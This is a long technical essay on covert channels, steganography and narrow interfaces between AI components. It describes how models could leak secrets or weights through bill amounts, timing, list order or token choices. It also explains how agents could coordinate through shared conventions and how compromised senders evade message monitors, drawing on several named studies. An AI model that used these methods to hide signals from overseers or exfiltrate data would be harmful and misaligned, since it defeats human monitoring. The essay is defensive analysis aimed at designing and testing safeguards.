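The operating system can stop the program from writing to its owner's files or sending the owner messages, but the owner still has to receive a bill. Suppose the work is worth about $50 and the program charges a 37-year-old customer $50.37. The price looks reasonable to the customer, but the owner can read the customer's age from the cents. If the bill can be any amount from $0.00 to $99.99, it has 10,000 possible values and can carry 13.3 bits. If the customer rejects any amount more than a dollar away from $50, 201 values remain, which can carry 7.7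 bits, still enough for an age. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

Eliminating the leak through the bill requires taking the choice of amount away from the program, which Lampson called masking. The customer calculates the bill from the vendor's published specifications, and the vendor can only accept or refuse the job, as with a purchase order. The vendor has to refuse before the program sees the data, because a later refusal would also be a signal. Many AI services charge by the token, so a model that decides how much to write has some control over the bill, which a flat fee would remove.

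Enforcing masking everywhere can require a lot of resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead, which requires fewer. Narrow interfaces take this approach.

### Counting the leak

Let X be the secret, Y the message, and N the number of messages the receiver can tell apart. If the sender is deterministic, each secret always produces the same message, so the sender sorts the possible secrets into at most N groups. The receiver learns only which group the secret belongs to.

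Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits. The information that Y gives about X is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The number of bits a message reveals about the secret is H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the receiver's uncertainty about the message before it arrives and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the secret. For a deterministic sender, H(Y | X) is zero. H(Y) is largest when all N messages are equally likely, so one message reveals at most log₂ N bits. A sender that picks messages partly at random can't exceed this limit, because H(Y) is still at most log₂ N and the randomness only increases H(Y | X), which is subtracted. There are at most Nᵏ sequences of k messages, so k messages reveal at most k log₂ N bits, even if the sender adapts each message to the ones before it.

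The same counting limits how well the receiver can guess. If its best guess was right with probability p before the message, its best guess afterwards is right with probability at most N × p. This is because the receiver can prepare one guess for each of the N messages, and each guess had probability at most p of being right.

A true/false message can at most double the chance of guessing a secret correctly. For a random four-digit PIN, the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2 in 10,000. If the secret is a yes or no with even odds, the chance can rise from 50% to 100%, so the bound gives no protection.

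### Timing, length and silence

N has to count everything the receiver can distinguish, not just the values in the schema. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which AI agents submit structured requests and never handle raw network traffic. They acknowledge that an agent could still signal through the time between requests, the length of an output, or whether it makes a request. An agent could also signal by choosing between equally valid contents.

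These extras can easily carry more information than the message itself. Suppose a component may send one true/false value each second, and the receiver can measure arrival times to the millisecond.

| What the sender can vary | Distinguishable outcomes | Capacity per second |
|---|---|---|
| the value | 2 | 1 bit |
| the value, or silence | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| the value and the millisecond of arrival | 2,000 | 11 bits |
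| the value, the millisecond, and 0 to 15 trailing spaces | 32,000 | 15 bits |

Trusted code can close most of this gap by rewriting each message at a fixed length and releasing it at a fixed moment. Zhao and colleagues suggest fixed time windows, padding, fixed schemas and rate limits. They expect these measures to shrink such channels but not eliminate them, and their paper describes a conceptual design without measuring what remains. If the system pads outputs to whole blocks, an observer can still count the blocks. A filler message can hide silence from someone watching the network but not from the receiver, so the designer should count "nothing to report" as another value the channel can carry.

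Some signals bypass the interface. In one of Lampson's examples, a program alternates between heavy computing and reading from disk, and another program on the same machine detects the change in speed. Even if the effect is faint and noisy, a suitable code can transmit a message reliably, though slowly. Two AI agents on a shared processor could in principle communicate this way. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so in practice N includes only the signals that someone has thought of.

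Closing a timing channel can also break a function the system needs. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a payroll system in which a confidential component confirms each request from a less confidential one. The confidential component can leak data by delaying its confirmations. If the designers remove the confirmations, the other component can't check whether the week's pay has gone through before it resets everyone's hours. Moskowitz and Kang solve this with a trusted buffer called the pump, which stores each request and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the confidential component's recent average response time.

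### The Orange Book's speed limits

The US government's criteria for judging secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, gave numerical guidelines for how much leakage was tolerable. They appeared in August 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a covert channel as "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal displayed text.

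Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Many slow channels are built deep into a system, and removing them could be very expensive or slow the system for everyone. But recording their use often takes few resources, so the guideline recommends being able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, wherever possible.

Moskowitz and Kang give an example of this tradeoff. In their database, an update goes through only if every user approves it, so a user with secret information can signal one bit by approving or refusing. The system can obscure the signal by making users refuse at random. In their model, if each of 15 users refuses 10% of the time, the leak falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but a legitimate update then takes nearly five attempts on average.

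The thresholds limit speed, but what a given speed allows depends on the size of the secret:

| Secret | Bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| A 200-character text | 1,314 | 13 seconds | 22 minutes | 3.7 hours |
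| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

Capacity can also mislead because, for a channel in continuous use, it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that takes one clock tick to send the first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers the first four bits without error in 15 ticks. They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity, which specifies what length of message may leak, in how much time, and with what accuracy.

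### Stealing a model takes many bits

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A large model's weights may fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 13.3 bits per message, a thief would need about 600 billion messages, which would take 19 years to send at one per millisecond. A thief who accepted a less precise copy could store each weight in fewer bits, but even a quarter of the data would take almost five years to send.

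Stealing all the weights through 10,000 channels at once would take 17 hours. A company therefore has to limit the total traffic leaving the place where it keeps the weights, as well as the traffic through each interface.

Anthropic lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the measures in its 2025 report on ASL-3, a security standard that aims to protect its model weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that these controls are meant to prevent theft of the entire weights. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, so outsiders may be unable to calculate how long a theft would take.

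### Checking answers by running the model again

A bandwidth limit can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. AI providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). An attacker who controls the servers that run the model could hide its weights in the wording of ordinary answers.

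Their defence relies on the fact that an honest answer leaves the server little choice. The prompt, the weights and the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) determine nearly every token. The check has three steps:

1. A trusted system logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample and runs a trusted copy of the model on it with the same seeds.
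3. The server estimates how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token, and flags the improbable ones.

Verifying an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the model can process the finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Verification can also be limited to a small sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such answer.

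Even honest runs sometimes differ because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and that order can vary with how busy the server is. In the experiments, rounding could change the choice of token at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use these positions. If Aₜ is the set of tokens the verifier would accept at position t, an answer can carry at most Σ log₂ |Aₜ| hidden bits.

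Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and the verifier would accept either of two tokens at 10 positions and only one token at every other position. The answer can then carry 10 bits, less than the message with three small fields. Without verification, it could carry about 8,300 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The check makes the interface narrow without a schema, because the verifier computes the permitted messages separately for each prompt.

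The measured protection is weaker than in this example, partly because the scores are imperfect. In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore add a second check, which treats a low-scoring token as less serious if the model ranked it among its top choices. On 500 prompts from real chats, the two checks together limited an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information that could otherwise leak. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

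The paper gives a false alarm rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions. For a service that checks a billion tokens a day, the first rate would allow up to 10 million false alarms a day, and the second would produce 100,000.

The bound also assumes that the attacker has no side channels such as timing, can't alter the logs or the verification server, and can't predict which answers the server will check. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the seeds, since they could otherwise try seeds until an honest run of the model produced the signal they wanted.

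A delay of 200 days gives a company time to find the intruder, and Rinberg and colleagues argue that a slow enough theft may yield a model that is no longer valuable. That loss of value is less reassuring if the worry is misuse, because an outdated model can still be dangerous. Half a percent of a terabyte is also 5 gigabytes a day, far more than a thief would need to steal passwords or encryption keys.

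### When one fact is enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's customer and argues that a limit on leaked information need not limit the harm. The argument has four premises:

1. **Some channel remains open.** The program has to produce a bill for its owner, and the customer can judge only whether the amount is roughly plausible.
2. **Both parties are strategic.** The program can reason about how the owner will interpret the bill, and the owner can reason about why the program chose that amount.
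3. **They share background knowledge.** Some choices stand out to both without any discussion. Game theorists call these Schelling points, after Thomas Schelling, who found that people asked to meet a stranger in New York without agreeing on a place often chose Grand Central Station.
4. **One small fact is very harmful.** The data contains a fact with few possible values that would do great damage if it got out, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, and both parties know that this is the fact that matters.

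The program therefore has to put only the fact's value in the bill, without explaining which fact it is, and the value may take a single bit. An ordinary faulty program might leak 13 arbitrary bits of a long medical file, which would probably be useless, but a strategic program can use one of its 13 bits to send the diagnosis.

Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents fit these premises because they learn their behaviour in training. Nobody can completely specify what such an agent will do. Agents that learn to cooperate settle on one of many equally good conventions, and an outsider generally can't predict which. Capable agents can also build hidden channels that are hard to detect.

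According to the note, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition often holds when the harm is spread over many bits, as with model weights, but it is very hard to meet when the harm comes from a single fact. Whether a patient has a particular diagnosis carries one bit of entropy if half of all patients have it, and only 0.011 bits if 1 in 1,000 do.

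Even meeting this condition may not be enough. Suppose trusted code flips each yes-or-no answer with 11% probability. This halves the channel's capacity to 0.5 bits, well below the 1 bit of entropy in a diagnosis with even odds. But anyone who believes the answers will still be right 89% of the time, and an insurer might act on that. Designers should use the stricter requirement that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the note, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

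The shared knowledge works as a codebook, and the classical theory already allowed for any code, so one might object that this is only compression. Schroeder de Witt accepts this but says the sender's freedom to choose the most harmful fact is new. The field of quantitative information flow also weighs leaks by their value to an attacker, though its models fix in advance what the attacker values. Moskowitz and Kang warned in 1994 that capacity is a poor guide when a secret is short. The note's main contribution is therefore to identify an easy mistake in designing narrow interfaces, which is to assume that leaking few bits does little harm.

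### What the two parties must already share

The program and its owner have to agree on how to signal a fact as well as on which fact matters. Suppose the program makes the number of cents on the bill odd if the patient has the diagnosis. The owner has to know that odd means yes. If the program is just as likely to use even for yes, the owner learns nothing from the bill. The owner also has to believe that the program is signalling, because about half the bills would be odd even if it weren't.

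Two copies of the same model could probably solve this problem most easily, because they would tend to reason their way to the same convention. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on the same salient choices in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that agents coordinate more reliably when they have shared documents, repeated interaction and common knowledge. But the note contains no original experiment in which an agent picks the most harmful fact in a private file and passes it to a partner through a plausible bill, so although it makes a good case that this is possible, it gives little idea of how often it would happen.

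A designer can make coordination harder by using models from different developers, erasing their memory between jobs, and giving the receiver no feedback on whether its guess was right. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next. None of this is certain to work, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text and may share many Schelling points.

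Withholding the harmful fact from the sender is often simpler. A program that schedules a clinic's appointments may not need the diagnoses, and under least privilege it would then have no access to them. This protection fails if the job requires the diagnosis or if the program can infer it, for example from a weekly appointment in the cancer ward.

Rate limits give little protection when each message concerns a different person. If a clinic receives one bill per patient, 100,000 bills can reveal 100,000 diagnoses at one bit each. Slowing the bills would slow the clinic's legitimate business just as much.

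Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as models improve. Better monitors can detect more signals and reduce the channel's capacity, but better agents can hide their signals better and choose more damaging facts to leak. If agents learn to authenticate their hidden messages, an overseer can no longer test for a channel by posing as one of them. This argument probably underrates the defenders, who can also use capable models to design and verify stricter limits on what agents may do.

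### Limiting what the receiver can do

In Lampson's example, such limits don't help, because the harm happens outside the system. Once the owner knows the diagnosis, no interface can stop the owner from selling it.

The designer has more control when the receiver is another component. In *Trident*'s invoice example, the worst payment the agent can make is $5,000 to the wrong vendor on file. The permitted actions set this limit, so it holds however many bits get through. Schroeder de Witt likewise concludes that a security argument has to consider which joint actions remain possible and how bad their consequences could be. FIDES's one-bit rule also needs a limit on permitted actions, because one bit can trigger a consequential action.

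Limiting actions is harder when secret information can make a harmless action harmful. Suppose a trading agent may only buy, sell or hold, with a limit of $10,000 a day. These actions look harmless, but if another component has read a confidential merger plan and signals "buy", an ordinary purchase becomes insider trading. The limit caps the profit, but the trade is illegal at any size. The designer therefore has to judge every permitted action as if the receiver knew everything the sender knows.

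## Hidden signals inside valid messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside another message that looks innocent. The program that put a customer's age into Lampson's bill was written to do this, but neural networks trained together sometimes do it without anyone intending it.

### The warden's problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are planning an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this story into a definition of security. Let P_C(m) be the probability that Alice writes letter m when she has nothing to hide, and P_S(m) the probability when she does. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are:

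D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log₂ (P_C(m) / P_S(m))

The sum runs over all possible letters. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the hiding is perfectly secure, because reading the letter doesn't help the warden guess. If D is at most ε and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the warden misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 93%. Over n independent letters, this minimum falls to 2^(−nε), which for 100 letters is about 0.1%. A bias too slight to notice in one message may therefore be obvious in a long log.

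The same model limits how much Alice can hide. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives that, under perfect security, the hidden information per message can't exceed the entropy of the innocent messages. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, showed that a sender can get arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose an honest component answers "no" 99% of the time. Its answers have an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a dishonest component that must look the same can hide at most 0.08 bits in each answer. A component that doesn't need to avoid detection can still use the whole bit that the type allows.

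Cachin warned that the definition's usefulness depends on how well the warden knows what innocent letters look like. If innocent letters were strings of random bits, an encrypted escape plan would be perfectly secure, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Nobody knows precisely the distribution of innocent prose from a language model. The designer of a narrow interface, unlike the warden, can prescribe what an innocent message looks like.

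### Five items in any order

Suppose an agent has to name the five most useful documents in an archive, and the schema accepts them in any order. Five documents can be listed in 5! = 120 orders, so the order can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of hidden information. If honest agents list documents in random order, all 120 orders are equally likely and no statistical test of single lists can detect the signal.

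Trusted code can remove all 6.9 bits by sorting the list, without understanding the documents or knowing whether there was a signal. But the sender can still signal through its choice of documents. If the archive holds 63 documents, there are about 7 million possible sets of five, so the choice can carry 22.7 bits. Neither sorting nor any other canonical form can remove these bits, because each set is a message with a different meaning.

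A sender may also be able to choose between writing 0.5 and 0.50, or between omitting an optional field and filling in its default value, and each choice can carry a bit. These choices are easy to remove. Order is harder to remove when it means something, such as "most useful first", because sorting by title would discard information the receiver needs. In that case, the designer can have trusted code rank the documents by something it can check itself, such as their dates, or accept that the order can carry 6.9 bits.

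### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a 2017 image-translation system that trains two networks together, produced an unintended hidden channel. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined a version in which one network turned aerial photographs into maps and the other turned maps into photographs. The networks trained on about 1,000 images of each kind. The training rewarded images that looked real and a close match between the original photograph and the one produced by converting it to a map and back.

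The reconstructed photographs matched the originals suspiciously well. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, and the dots reappeared in the reconstruction even though the roof was plain grey on the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint pattern in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

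Many different photographs fit the same map, so a map with no hidden code doesn't contain enough information to restore the original photograph. But the second network was trained to restore it, and training also penalised visible changes to the map. The networks met both requirements by passing a faint code through the map. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a channel to the map image to carry the missing detail openly, but left testing this for later. Their suggestion also makes sense for typed messages, because if training scores the receiver on something the schema leaves out, it rewards the sender for hiding that information in another field.

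### Concepts that carry more than their names suggest

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a typed interface in the middle. Its first half estimates a few named concepts, such as whether a patient's tremors have increased, and its second half makes a prediction from those estimates alone. A doctor can then read the estimates and correct any that are wrong. This works only if each estimate measures the concept it is named for.

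Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all images of 4s and 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and the second half of the model should have done no better than chance. It was right 69% of the time. The first half reported each concept as a probability that depended on how closely the digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and these probabilities revealed a good deal about the digit's shape. The first half had not been trained to pass on information for this task, because Mahinpei and colleagues finished training it before they introduced the task.

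Training the halves together can make the problem worse. In another test, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given only the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third number in the fields for the other two.

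Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure such leakage by comparing a predicted concept ĉ with its true value c. If y is the correct answer to the task, the leak is the extra information that ĉ gives about y:

leak = I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

Suppose y is "yes" if either of two concepts is true, and each concept is true half the time, independently of the other. The true value of the first concept gives 0.31 bits about y. A predicted value for that concept that encoded y completely would give 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits would have leaked. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form and put little weight on getting the concepts right, the predicted values for the first concept followed y more closely than they followed the concept itself. A second score measures how much one concept reveals about another. Together,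 the two scores predicted well how a model would behave when somebody corrected its concepts.

An incomplete list of concepts is one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training may push signs of it into the number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in mostly synthetic tests that the number of features and concepts also strongly affects leakage.

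Training the sender and receiver separately helps prevent hidden signals, as does limiting messages to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues argue that nothing can leak if the concepts are binary and engineers train each half separately on true values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected. Both can be right, because the errors in a binary field may form a revealing pattern, but a receiver trained only on correct values hasn't learned to read it.

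One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the pictures, and train the model again. With ten classes of image, accuracy should fall to 10%, and any higher accuracy indicates a leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports one design that passed and another that leaked strongly because its second half took continuous values as input. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had almost no leakage because it bypassed the concepts and made its predictions directly from the image.

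### Traits that pass through numbers

Even a list of numbers, which looks like one of the safest types, can carry traits from one model to another. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises a *Nature* study of this effect by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a favourite animal or tree through its prompt, had it produce purely numerical data, and trained another model, the student, on the numbers. The student named the same favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the first model, the teacher, had no favourite. A teacher with harmful tendencies passed those on as well, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. The effect, which they call subliminal learning, occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and they don't know how it works.

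Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, as a strict validator would. They then trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the teacher's instructions.

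Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning easy to disrupt. They trained their models with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called the rank. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened or vanished at very low or high ranks, and it vanished when training adjusted all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That may be true of the models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains GPT-4.1, so the original result could have another cause.

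The effect also depended on the prompt. One student, a Qwen model, was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. This makes the channel unreliable for an attacker but also easy to miss, since testers could easily have used the usual prompt and concluded that nothing had been transmitted.

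A numeric type doesn't protect a receiver that trains on the messages. Although each answer is small, 10,000 answers of ten three-digit numbers each could carry about a million bits in total. A company that saves the messages between two components and later trains the receiver on them may pass on the sender's traits, which no validator or human reader could detect in any single message. The risk is probably greatest if both components run the same model. Training the receiver on other data avoids this risk.

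In both studies, the students' behaviour changed because training changed their weights or added to them. The results don't imply that a model picks up traits just by reading numbers. The weights of the scheduling assistant's calendar model stay fixed while it reads a list of slots, so neither study gives a reason to expect it to pick up the email model's preferences. A receiver with fixed weights could still decode a hidden signal if it already had the ability to read it, but this would be ordinary steganography.

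### What a monitor can learn from the messages

A monitor can compare a component's messages with those of an honest sender, but the messages can match perfectly in their statistics and still leak information. Suppose a monitor is meant to keep diagnoses from leaving a clinic, and each message contains a yes-or-no field that an honest sender fills by tossing a coin. If half of all patients have a certain condition, a dishonest sender can use the field to report whether each patient has it, and "yes" and "no" will still be equally likely. The monitor could detect the difference only if it had access to the diagnosis behind each message.

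In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this and measure its effect. They had a small language model read invented incident records and, for each one, write a three-line message giving the incident's fault domain, severity and a summary. A conventional program read the first two lines and sent the incident along one of 16 routes. The records also contained administrative details that routing didn't need, including one secret yes-or-no fact.

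A compromised sender then signalled this fact through its choice of messages. An accomplice recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds, and the incidents still took the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. The compromised sender slightly changed how often certain messages appeared. A more careful one kept these frequencies almost the same as the honest sender's, and the accomplice still recovered the fact in 97.7% of rounds.

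The table gives the probability that a monitor ranks a dishonest message, or group of 16 messages, as more suspicious than an honest one. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Careless sender, 1 message | Careless sender, 16 messages | Careful sender, 1 message | Careful sender, 16 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for odd structure or wording | 0.49–0.50 | – | 0.49–0.50 | – |
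| Knows the careless sender's method | 0.645 | 0.972 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the secret fact | – | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |

Detection improves from 1 message to 16 because evidence accumulates, as Cachin's model predicts. But the monitor had to know the method in advance, and at a threshold with few false alarms, it still caught only 56% of the groups. Pandey and colleagues also prove, for a balanced case, that the careless sender is harder to detect when the honest sender is more discreet, because the dishonest messages then have less of a pattern to distort.

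The experiment used one small model and 64 invented records, so the exact scores may not carry over to other systems. The general concern still applies. Pandey and colleagues cite studies from 2026 that found that capable agents can build hidden channels in free text. Simple text filters are unlikely to stop these channels because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, an attacker can get past a filter for improbable wording by keeping to probable wording.

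### Taking away the sender's choices

A canonical form worked much better in the same experiment. Trusted code read the route from each message, discarded the text, and passed on one of 17 fixed messages, one for each route and one for "reject". The accomplice then recovered the secret fact in 49.95% of rounds, no better than chance. The routing program made the same decision before and after the change in all 57,344 comparisons, so the protection did not reduce accuracy.

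A choice among seventeen messages can carry 4.1 bits, but almost none of this capacity was available for the secret. When the sender gives the correct route, the canonical message depends only on that route, so only a wrong route can carry a signal. On each route the secret was "yes" for half the records, and Pandey and colleagues prove that in this case a message reveals at most 2ε bits about the secret, where ε is the share of incidents misrouted. The careless sender misrouted 1.4%, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits. This limit holds even if the sender and its accomplice share a secret key. The interface therefore comes close to what Schroeder de Witt asks for, a channel that carries almost no information about the harmful fact.

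The limit helps only if somebody checks a sample of routes, because a sender can leak more by misrouting more. It also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the secret. A canonical form is less useful for the agent that chooses five documents, since there may be many defensible choices and no way to count errors.

The canonical message also stopped an accidental leak, because it had no place for administrative details. The honest model's prompt forbade it to disclose these details, yet 18.8% of the messages it wrote stated at least one.

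A system that needs free text can instead remove most of the sender's random choices. Rinberg and colleagues do this by running a trusted copy of the model with the same seed. Their check can expose an attacker who tampers with the server, but not a model that learned to hide signals during training, because the trusted copy would produce the same signals.

Another option for text is to have a second model paraphrase each message, in the hope of keeping the meaning and removing any code in the phrasing. But Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that some codes survive rewording. For example, a code in the order of the arguments would survive a paraphraser that rewrote one sentence at a time.

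Paraphrasing is no more reliable as a test. Anthropic has used it to look for hidden content in the reasoning its models write before answering. Its researchers trained one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, and treated a difference in performance as a sign of hidden content. Anwar and colleagues argue that either outcome can mislead. The copies may perform equally well despite hidden content, because the paraphrase preserved a hidden code or because the base model never learned to use it. A difference in performance may also arise because the paraphraser dropped a legitimate step in the reasoning.

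### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose to look for hidden content through its effect on the receiver. They give the same message to the receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and set both a task. If the message helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can read. Let I_rec and I_sen be the improvements in their scores. The normalised steganographic gap is

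gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose both models are right 50% of the time without the message, and with it the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The receiver improves by 40 points and the sentinel by 10, so the gap is (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75, meaning three-quarters of the message's usefulness is hidden from the sentinel. The test doesn't require knowing what innocent messages look like, so it can in principle detect even a code that is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition.

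In February 2026 Anwar and colleagues judged that language models were not yet skilled enough at hiding information for a good test, so they planted codes themselves. They trained a model to track a series of coin flips using four code words for heads and tails, and had it read back its own reasoning. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had none of the code words, 0.29 with one that had two of them, and about zero with an identical copy of the receiver. The gap also shrank when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the code more often.

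The measure can also improve paraphrasing. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning so that the gap was small and the receiver's answer stayed the same. The model nearly closed the gap by turning the code into something the sentinel could use. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer did not do this.

The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. Anwar and colleagues also taught GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 understood more of it than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. They suspect that models from the same family share patterns that help them decode one another's messages, though stricter safety training in GPT-5 could also explain the difference. If the sentinel is too closely related to the receiver, it may read the code easily, and the test will detect nothing. If it is much weaker, it may gain more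 than the receiver does from a message with nothing hidden in it, which makes the gap negative.

The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the digits alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the original arithmetic problem, because the digits were enough to solve it, but large when the task was to tell whether the text contained a remark about being under evaluation. An auditor who tried only the arithmetic would have missed the remark.

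A message can also carry unwanted information when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. In the training data, every Welsh applicant was accepted and every English one was rejected, and the training penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write favourably about the Welsh and unfavourably about the English. A sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries as well as the receiver did, so the test found no hidden code, even though the summaries carried the bias into the decisions.

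Typed messages suit the test in some ways. The auditor must be able to replay a message and observe the response safely, and a trusted program could easily send the same list of slots to two calendar models with dummy calendars. But the effect must also appear during the test, in the behaviour of a receiver the auditor can watch. The incident-routing program worked almost equally well with messages from the honest and the compromised sender, so a test that scored only its routing would have found almost nothing, even though the accomplice who wanted the secret could have been anyone who saw the messages.

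## What narrowing costs in capability

The limits that keep a component from leaking a secret also keep it from passing on useful information. For a few tasks, engineers can calculate exactly how narrow a link can be before the system fails, but for most language model tasks they can only build the system and measure how much worse it performs.

### A task with an exact minimum

Suppose a sensor watches an unstable machine and reports to a controller that can't see it. The machine's deviation from its target, x, triples at every step unless the controller makes a correction, u:

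next x = 3x + u

At the start, given the controller's information, x could be anywhere in an interval 1 metre wide. One step later the interval is 3 metres wide. A correction can move the interval but can't shrink it, so the controller needs a message from the sensor identifying which part of the interval x is in. If the sensor can send any of N messages, it can divide the interval into N equal parts, and the width changes by a factor of 3/N per step.

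| Possible messages | Bits per step | Change in width per step | Width after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | × 1.5 | 58 m |
| 3 | 1.58 | × 1 | 1 m |
| 4 | 2 | × 0.75 | 5.6 cm |

With three messages the uncertainty never shrinks, so bringing the machine to rest takes more than log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits per step. The sensor can send a different number of bits at each step. Eight bits over five steps, an average of 1.6, are just enough because 2⁸ = 256 is slightly more than 3⁵ = 243.

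The data-rate theorem extends this result to linear systems whose state consists of several numbers. Each eigenvalue of such a system, λ, is the factor by which deviations in one direction grow or shrink per step, and it is unstable if its magnitude is greater than 1. For a system and a channel without noise, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) summarises the theorem, stabilisation requires a capacity C of

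C > Σ log₂ |λ|, summed over the unstable eigenvalues

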